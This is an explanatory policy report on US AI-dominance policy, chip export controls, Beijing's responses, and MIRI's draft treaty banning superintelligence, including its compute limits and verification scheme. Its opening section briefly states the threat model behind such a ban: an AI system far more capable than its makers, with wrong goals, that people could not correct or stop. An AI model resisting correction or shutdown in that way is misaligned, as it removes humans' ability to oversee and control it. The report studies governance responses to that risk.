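# American AI Dominance Policy and Whether China Would Accept a Ban on Superintelligence

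## What would China be asked to accept, and why does American policy bear on its answer?

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many AI companies aim to build it, and some researchers want governments to forbid it. Their worry starts with how developers train AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers inside a system until it performs well, and no one can yet tell from those numbers what the system would do in circumstances unlike its training. If a system far more capable than its makers had the wrong goals, people might be unable to correct or stop it, and these researchers think human extinction is a possible result.

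A ban on superintelligence is an international agreement that forbids developing it and limits the training and research that lead to it. It goes further than pacing, in which states agree to slow frontier AI development without stopping it. The idea has support outside specialist circles. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, had signed an open letter calling for a moratorium.

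Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a ban would fail if either country stayed out. But the American government declared in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that it means to dominate the field, and it restricts the AI chips that China can buy. If the United States proposed a ban, China would have to reconcile the proposal with these policies.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are now supposed to use the new term for AI of every kind, including the AI in a competition for schoolchildren. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still use the old one. An American official who talks about "super intelligence"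 may therefore mean ordinary chatbots, and an offer to limit it would need a definition before Beijing could assess it.

### The agreement that MIRI drafted

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a detailed example of a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary and precedents. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. MIRI advocates a long halt. In its *Summary* (2026) of four possible responses to advanced AI, it judges the other three to carry unacceptable risk.

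Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in their introduction as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", and in Article II as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against the second definition, so under the article parties also presume that any unauthorised training above the agreed limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, China would be accepting limits on computation that apply to the kind of AI it already makes.

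The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running those models but could not substantially retrain them. Scher and colleagues set the maximum below existing practice because training methods improve. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with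 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

Parties to the agreement would prohibit or supervise research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across sites that escape monitoring, more efficient AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. The chip clauses may be the hardest part for China to accept. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. China is trying to reproduce each step of that supply chain, though MIRI judges its progress slow, and a freeze on chip research would stop the effort partway.

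Chips also make a ban verifiable, because frontier training needs thousands of them. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party would locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, move it to a declared facility, and submit a register of locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At eight-bit precision and half their peak speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of an unregistered cluster of this size could cross the monitoring threshold but would struggle to reach the prohibited range.

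Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The United States would therefore keep its veto over the equipment China wants for its own industry, and China would have formally agreed to it. China would also gain a veto it does not have now, over equipment bound for American factories.

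Verification means the inspections and technical checks parties use to confirm that others are keeping an agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and reruns of declared computing jobs to see whether the results match. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and could place auditors in high-risk organisations. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared these checks with the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow verified each other's nuclear reductions.

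An Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, would govern all this by consensus. An earlier MIRI proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has a council of fifteen that decides mostly by majority, so China would hold one vote among many. The November text gives China parity with the United States and a veto, which should make the agreement easier for Beijing to accept but would weaken enforcement. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering, including satellites and other remote sensing, which both countries promise not to interfere with.

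If credible evidence showed that a state was trying to build superintelligence, other parties could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, to military strikes on its AI facilities. A party that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that signed and later decided that the other side had deceived it could not simply resume where it had stopped, so China would have to settle any doubts about American intentions before signing.

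Other countries would join later to gain access to supervised computing power and avoid trade restrictions, including a ban on buying AI chips from members. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states or restrain those that stayed out. Taiwan needs its own arrangement, and they suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement without becoming a party, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

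### Who would go first

The agreement's articles do not specify how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it takes effect, or the order in which states must join. Its deadlines run from the date it takes effect. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes a bilateral deal that other nations join later, so the United States and China would join at the same time.

An appendix sketches a hypothetical path to that point, which Scher and colleagues do not recommend as a plan. Nearly all the steps involving the two powers are joint. Their heads of state first issue a declaration on responsible AI development, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two powers then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training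 runs. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps.

MIRI has a practical reason to want the United States and China to stop together. It estimates that an American pause without China might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That figure dates from 2025 and concerns a full halt. A smaller American step, taken to show good faith while development continued, would sacrifice far less of the American lead, and the estimate has no bearing on whether such a step would persuade Beijing. MIRI also finds it plausible that one of the two governments is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only has serious doubts. The more convinced government would presumably have to persuade the other, but the agreement contains no procedure for that.

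MIRI's list of interim steps includes hotlines between the two governments and research on verification. It also includes updating export controls as the technology changes and keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries. A government preparing for a ban might take the last two steps, but so might one that wanted to stay ahead of China permanently.

### Why the same request can mean two things

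If an American president proposed the MIRI text, the motive could be fear of superintelligence. But a government mainly interested in its lead might also find the text attractive, because American companies would keep the models they had already trained and chip research would stop while American designs were ahead. Chinese officials cannot observe the motive, so they can only estimate how much more likely the offer would be under one motive than under the other.

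Probability theory puts this in one line:

odds of a safety motive after the offer = odds before × (chance of the offer given a safety motive ÷ chance of the offer given a wish to keep the lead)

If Beijing puts the probability that Washington is motivated by safety at 20 per cent, or odds of one to four, and thinks a government seeking dominance would be just as likely to offer a ban, the offer leaves that probability unchanged. An action four times as likely from a government with a safety motive as from one seeking dominance would raise it to 50 per cent. Years of American statements about dominance lower the starting probability, and what Washington does alongside the offer determines how far Beijing revises it.

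Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the risk that inspections leak sensitive information. A government bent on dominance would not readily admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres or give Beijing a veto over its largest training runs. Offering the complete MIRI package would therefore be better evidence of a safety motive than a bare appeal to slow down, which requires the speaker to give up almost nothing.

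Verification removes only some of the doubt. Inspectors can establish whether American companies have stopped training large models, but not whether the terms were chosen to leave China permanently behind in chips, or whether Washington would agree to lift the restrictions once superintelligence could be built safely. Lifting them would take consensus, so the stronger party could refuse in order to keep its advantage. China could do the same if the freeze came to favour it.

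### Distrust, demand and pretext

People who blame American policy for Chinese reluctance often conflate three claims. One is that chip controls and American talk of dominance make Chinese officials distrust an offer to stop building superintelligence and read it as an attempt to hold their country back. If that distrust is the main obstacle, a believable change in American conduct should make agreement more likely, even if China wants advanced AI as much as before.

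Export controls could also increase China's demand for AI, because a country that a rival has cut off from an important technology has more reason to build its own. China might then want powerful AI and a domestic chip industry so much that it would reject a ban even if an American government it trusted proposed it. Relaxing the controls would reduce that demand slowly at best, because the factories, research programmes and officials in charge of them would remain.

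The claim about pretext is the least hopeful. On this view, Beijing would refuse anyway, because it wants the economic and military benefits of AI or does not believe in the danger, and American policy only gives it a respectable public reason. If Washington changed its policy, Beijing would lose that reason but still refuse. All three claims can be partly true at once, and different claims can be true of different people within the Chinese government.

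China's complaints about export controls could have several motives. At the first official talks between the two countries on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who were motivated to get the controls lifted. Chinese officials might have pressed for this to test the sincerity of a country they distrusted, because they wanted the chips, or because they preferred any subject to limits on their own AI. They might also have been willing to make a deal but wanted something in return. Carnegie wants Washington to refuse any trade of chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024.

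Some evidence suggests that pretext is not the full explanation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" over AI. Leaders who raise this danger unprompted have their own reason to consider limits. But MIRI chose the statements to show willingness, and in the official ones, Chinese officials call for rules, early warning and international coordination without offering to stop development.

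## What has Washington said it wants from AI?

Washington already wanted the largest possible lead in advanced technology before Trump's second term. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered at a technology summit on 16 September, President Joe Biden's adviser said export controls should no longer follow a "sliding scale". Under that approach, the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. For foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

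A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to slow its rival down, while one that wants to stay two generations ahead can tolerate the rival's progress as long as its own companies progress equally fast. Sullivan did not name China in this part of the speech, though he later warned of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". He also said the restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield.

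Sullivan was talking about chips, and he did not think that seeking a lead ruled out diplomacy. After leaving office, he described the Biden administration's later China policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while holding intensive talks to keep the competition from turning into conflict. He thought this approach could survive the arrival of very powerful AI.

### From leadership to dominance

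Trump set out his own AI policy in *Executive Order 14179* (2025) on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. The order's title uses the word "leadership", but its policy clause commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The text does not distinguish between the two words or mention China or any other rival. Trump gave senior advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve the policy. He also told agencies to find measures taken under Biden's AI order that conflicted with the policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The order uses the general definition of AI in federal law, so it covers the whole technology, and it sets no target of building superintelligence.

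The White House published the advisers' plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. They reasoned that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Trump goes further in a quotation at the front, calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

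The plan has three pillars. The first is faster innovation. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wanted companies "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", and proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules. They quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The second pillar is infrastructure: data centres, chip factories and the electricity to run them. Officials complain on the government's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The third pillar is international diplomacy and security.

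The first pillar addresses safety. The officials concede that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. People who want a ban start from the same observation, but the White House officials worry mainly that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They propose research on understanding and controlling AI, but do not suggest that companies wait for the results before building more powerful systems.

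### China in the international pillar

In the third pillar, diplomacy mostly means building an alliance around American products. The United States would sell its "full AI technology stack", from hardware and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join. The officials argue that if it failed to meet the demand, these countries would come to depend on America's rivals instead.

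China appears by name in this pillar only in the part on international bodies. The White House lists several that have proposed rules or strategies for AI, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. It complains that too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wants American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to argue for innovation and American values, and to "counter authoritarian influence". It does not propose leaving these bodies.

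The passages on chips refer to "foreign adversaries" and "countries of concern" instead. The officials argue that Washington should deny them advanced computing power because it brings economic growth and new military capabilities. They recommend features that reveal a chip's location, help from intelligence agencies in tracing diverted chips, and controls on the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. They also say allies should adopt the same controls and not "backfill", which means selling what American companies may not. If allies refuse, the officials suggest using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to certain foreign goods made with American technology.

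The location features could also help inspectors enforce a ban, since they would need to know where the chips were. But the plan proposes the features to keep chips away from adversaries, and its international pillar contains no proposal to negotiate with Beijing. The pillar does cover some shared dangers. The officials want to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or nuclear weapons, and they want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They hope other countries will adopt the screening too, but they have allies in mind as partners.

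### Rejecting global governance

Two months after the plan appeared, Kratsios took a harder line at the UN Security Council, saying the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on dealing with AI-caused disasters.

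Kratsios repeated the message at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In New York he had objected to control by international bodies. His New Delhi statement does not mention such bodies, so it could cover any worldwide rule, including one that governments enforced themselves.

The administration wants other countries to adopt American AI standards. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, says the administration prefers to set standards in practice by spreading American technology. A country that builds its hospitals and ministries on American chips and models adopts the rules that come with them, without a treaty. This method would do little to achieve a ban on superintelligence, because China is building its own chips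 and models and would have to agree to limits on them.

### The rhetoric of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Two other heads of leading American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, publicly agreed. Altman added that the companies would need the US government's help with international coordination. They were calling for slower development rather than a ban, so Trump's replies are only indirect evidence of how he would respond to a proposed ban.

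His first reply, in Ireland the next day, allowed for some rules. According to ABC News in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump said "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he also said that losing the American edge to China would be a national security threat.

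By 14 September Trump was angrier, writing on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. But he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Trump therefore seems to accept that an AI company can do harm and that the state may stop it, but he rejects standing regulation, which would leave less to his own judgement.

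On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before President Xi Jinping arrived at the White House, he posted that "super intelligence", by which he meant AI in general, would be a big topic. He continued, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." He meant leaving the rules where they are, not the technology itself, since he added that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. The Business Times, in *'Under human control'* (2026), also took the post as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails.

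The claim about China's position was doubtful, since hours later Xi said beside Trump that the two countries could and should keep AI development "always under human control". The American position was not uniform either. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The administration offered China this bilateral safety arrangement in the same week that it publicly denounced global schemes.

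Trump returned to the subject on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. Reports differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation, which is an important difference. IANS, drawing on White House press pool reports, wrote in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) that he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Castillo and Kurtenbach wrote in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology. The Turkish agency Anadolu also used "globalist regulation" in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026).

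One version is presumably a mishearing. If Trump said "robust", he ruled out any strong rule, including one that he and Xi might agree on. If he said "globalist", he repeated his September position, which had not prevented Bessent's proposal. Either way, his tone had changed since his "hoax" posts. He called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. The speech came days after Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

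### The administration's case for staying ahead

Two arguments underlie the slogans. The first is that an American lead protects the country against rivals' dangerous uses of AI. If adversaries lack computing power, they will be slower to develop AI for weapons or cyberattacks. The White House adds that, while the United States is ahead, the risks in American models preview the capabilities adversaries will soon have. For example, if testers find that an American model can help design a dangerous virus, the government has some months to improve the screening of DNA orders before a foreign model can do the same.

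This is a reasonable argument about misuse, where the danger comes from whoever controls the AI. It is weaker if the danger is that people lose control of superintelligence, because the leading country would probably be the first to build it. A lead would then help only if that country used it to stop and make its systems safe while others were still behind. If MIRI's 2025 estimate of a lead of about six months is right, there would not be much time to do this. Trump told reporters in Ireland that winning would help to address the risks, but the ABC News report contains no explanation of how.

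The other argument is that if the United States slowed down alone, China would take the lead. Some people who want a slower pace share this worry. ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that when Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". If the less cautious country took the lead, the United States would have lost its advantage and the world would be little safer.

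But a ban would stop both countries, so the argument applies only if China might secretly break it, leaving the United States to slow down alone. The argument therefore depends on how well inspectors could detect hidden training, and a government that sincerely held it would want to find out. In the September remarks that ABC News reported, neither Trump nor Johnson considered a halt that would also bind China.

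### Leading, winning and dominating

American officials use these three words interchangeably, but each has different consequences for a ban. A country can lead a rival even when both have stopped advancing. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Under MIRI's draft agreement, American companies would keep running their existing models, so the United States could meet that goal after a halt.

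The finishing line in the space race was the Moon landing, but the Action Plan's introduction does not identify an equivalent for AI. If it is superintelligence, a ban would end the race. If winning means that most of the world uses American chips, models and standards, which is the aim of the plan's export programme, companies could still compete in the kinds of AI that a ban allowed.

Dominance depends on the rival's position as well as one's own. A rival with a veto can challenge the leader, so an American president who signed MIRI's draft could not still claim "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. A halt that kept China permanently behind would be compatible with dominance, but Beijing would then be right to distrust the offer.

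| Phrase | Speaker and date | Room for a mutual halt |
|---|---|---|
| "as large of a lead as possible" | Sullivan, September 2022 | Some, if Washington expects its lead to shrink without one |
| "global AI dominance" | Trump, January 2025 | Only on terms that keep China behind |
| "totally reject global governance of AI" | Kratsios, February 2026 | Perhaps a pact between two governments, but no worldwide ban |
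| "whoever wins AI wins" | Trump, 13 September 2026 | Some, if winning does not require superintelligence |
| "a HOAX" | Trump, 14 September 2026 | None, because there would be no danger to prevent |
| "exactly where it is" | Trump, 24 September 2026 | None for new limits, though talks continued |
| Against "any form of robust regulation" | Trump, 19 November 2026 (IANS) | None |
| Against "globalist" regulation | The same speech (Castillo and Kurtenbach) | A pact between two governments |

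It is hardest to tell whether Kratsios's objection applies to MIRI's draft. The draft's council has only two members, so no foreign majority could use it to impose rules on American companies. But Washington might accept the council and still regard international inspections of American data centres as the centralised control it has rejected.

None of these statements legally prevents Trump from changing the policy. A president can revoke an executive order with another, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the Action Plan is a set of recommendations to federal agencies. If Trump came to believe that superintelligence was dangerous, he could drop the dominance policy quickly, but his successor could restore it just as quickly. That risk would matter to a Chinese government deciding whether to shut down its largest AI projects.

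## What have the American chip controls done, and how has Beijing answered them?

The chip controls affect Chinese companies more directly than any other measure in the dominance policy. These American export rules restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. Most of them require exporters to get a licence before sending listed goods to listed destinations. BIS may approve most applications, refuse nearly all of them or judge each one separately, and it can switch between these policies without changing its lists. A chip that a Chinese company could not buy last month may therefore be for sale again, although the written rule has hardly changed.

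China belongs to Country Group D:5, the BIS label for countries under an American arms embargo. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that are subject to their own licence requirements. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so BIS uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule to control goods that never enter the United States.

To decide which chips are too powerful, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

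989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. A manufacturer cannot get a chip under the limit by quoting its speed in a different number format.

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The controls also cover some weaker chips with high performance relative to their silicon area.

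| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | None since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | On sale until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | On sale until April 2025; Washington agreed to new sales in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Under licence since December 2025 |
| B200 | 36,000 | None |

### The Biden administration's rules

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan called for the largest possible lead. They covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, as well as chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

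On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and adopted the TPP limit, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the limit. It was much slower at calculation but had plenty of fast memory, so it suited inference, which means running models that have already been trained. On 2 December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and on more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added about 140 companies to the Entity List.

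Near the end of its term, the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025 as a framework for the spread of AI models and large groups of chips. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced quotas, and China remained shut out. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some advanced models.

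The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS said the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation and offended trading partners it had relegated to a second tier. China gained little from the withdrawal because the older controls aimed at it stayed in force.

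### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay critical of the controls, attributes the move to supporters' view that inference was the last choke point, because AI systems that reason at length or act on their own need a great deal of it.

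The ban lasted three months. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the H20 restriction as a negotiating chip that Washington had used in trade talks with China.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, this time in return for a 25 per cent share of the sales. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In eight months, Washington had gone from refusing China a chip of 2,370 TPP to offering one almost seven times as powerful. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

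### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips they could not buy. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, a data centre in Malaysia could legally buy Nvidia's best chips and let engineers in Beijing use them over the internet.

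The best-known supplier was Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that it also smuggled some into China, which Megaspeed denies. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, though it later said it had located substantially all of them.

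BIS had already confirmed on 31 May 2026 that companies with a Chinese parent needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even if they operated outside China. But its guidance did not stop them from renting chips that somebody else owned.

BIS closed most of that gap on 16 November with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. BIS will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions. The rule exempts computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and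 social media. It uses "SI" to mean AI in general and has no special provision for superintelligence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume, in the new section 744.24 of the regulations, as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The count applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a unified whole, so a company might stay below it by renting in separate places. On the assumptions used earlier for MIRI's limits (8-bit numbers and half of peak speed), 760 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft permits in a training run. A Chinese company could therefore stay just below the American threshold and, by training a little longer, produce a model that the draft would forbid. The threshold restricts how much computing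 power a rival can rent. It was not designed to keep AI below a dangerous level, and American companies can train models of any size in the same data centres.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

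Companies reacted before the deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. The paper also points out a remaining gap, since Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

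BIS issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. Beijing could easily read the timing as pressure or an insult, but events in Washington explain it at least as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying, although he was back in the job by early December. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual.

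### Beijing's words

Two Chinese ministries replied on 17 November. The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in trade between China and other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way". But it asked Washington to return to consultations.

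Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is the usual Chinese term for applying American law abroad. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo also accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. This accusation is a version of Beijing's usual charge of "containment", meaning American efforts to hold back China's development.

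EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures without specifying any, and that Xi met Trump two days later as planned.

When Washington issued guidance on AI chips in May 2026, China's commerce ministry also accused it of abusing export controls and disrupting the supply chain. But lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the guidance was more a clarification than a new curb. Chinese officials evidently protest routinely, so the force of their language does not show how much a measure hurts, and their actions are a better guide to what they think.

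### Minerals, Nvidia and domestic chips

China's most effective means of retaliation is its control of minerals that other countries need. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. On 3 December 2024, a day after the Biden administration's last big tightening of chip controls on China, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

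Rare earths gave Beijing more power. These metals go into the magnets of electric motors, aircraft and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some car factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. The requirement came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so chip controls were at most part of the reason for it, though the Cairo Review counts the rare earth measures among China's retaliation for American controls.

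China's actions that autumn were more closely linked to export controls. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. These covered some goods that foreign factories make with Chinese materials, copying the logic of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October.

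Chinese officials also turned against the chips that Washington allowed China to buy. On 31 July 2025, soon after the H20 became available again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged security risks. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator cited American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips, which the White House had recommended in its Action Plan eight days earlier. Location tracking could also help to verify a ban, but Beijing first encountered it as a tool for enforcing export controls against China. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

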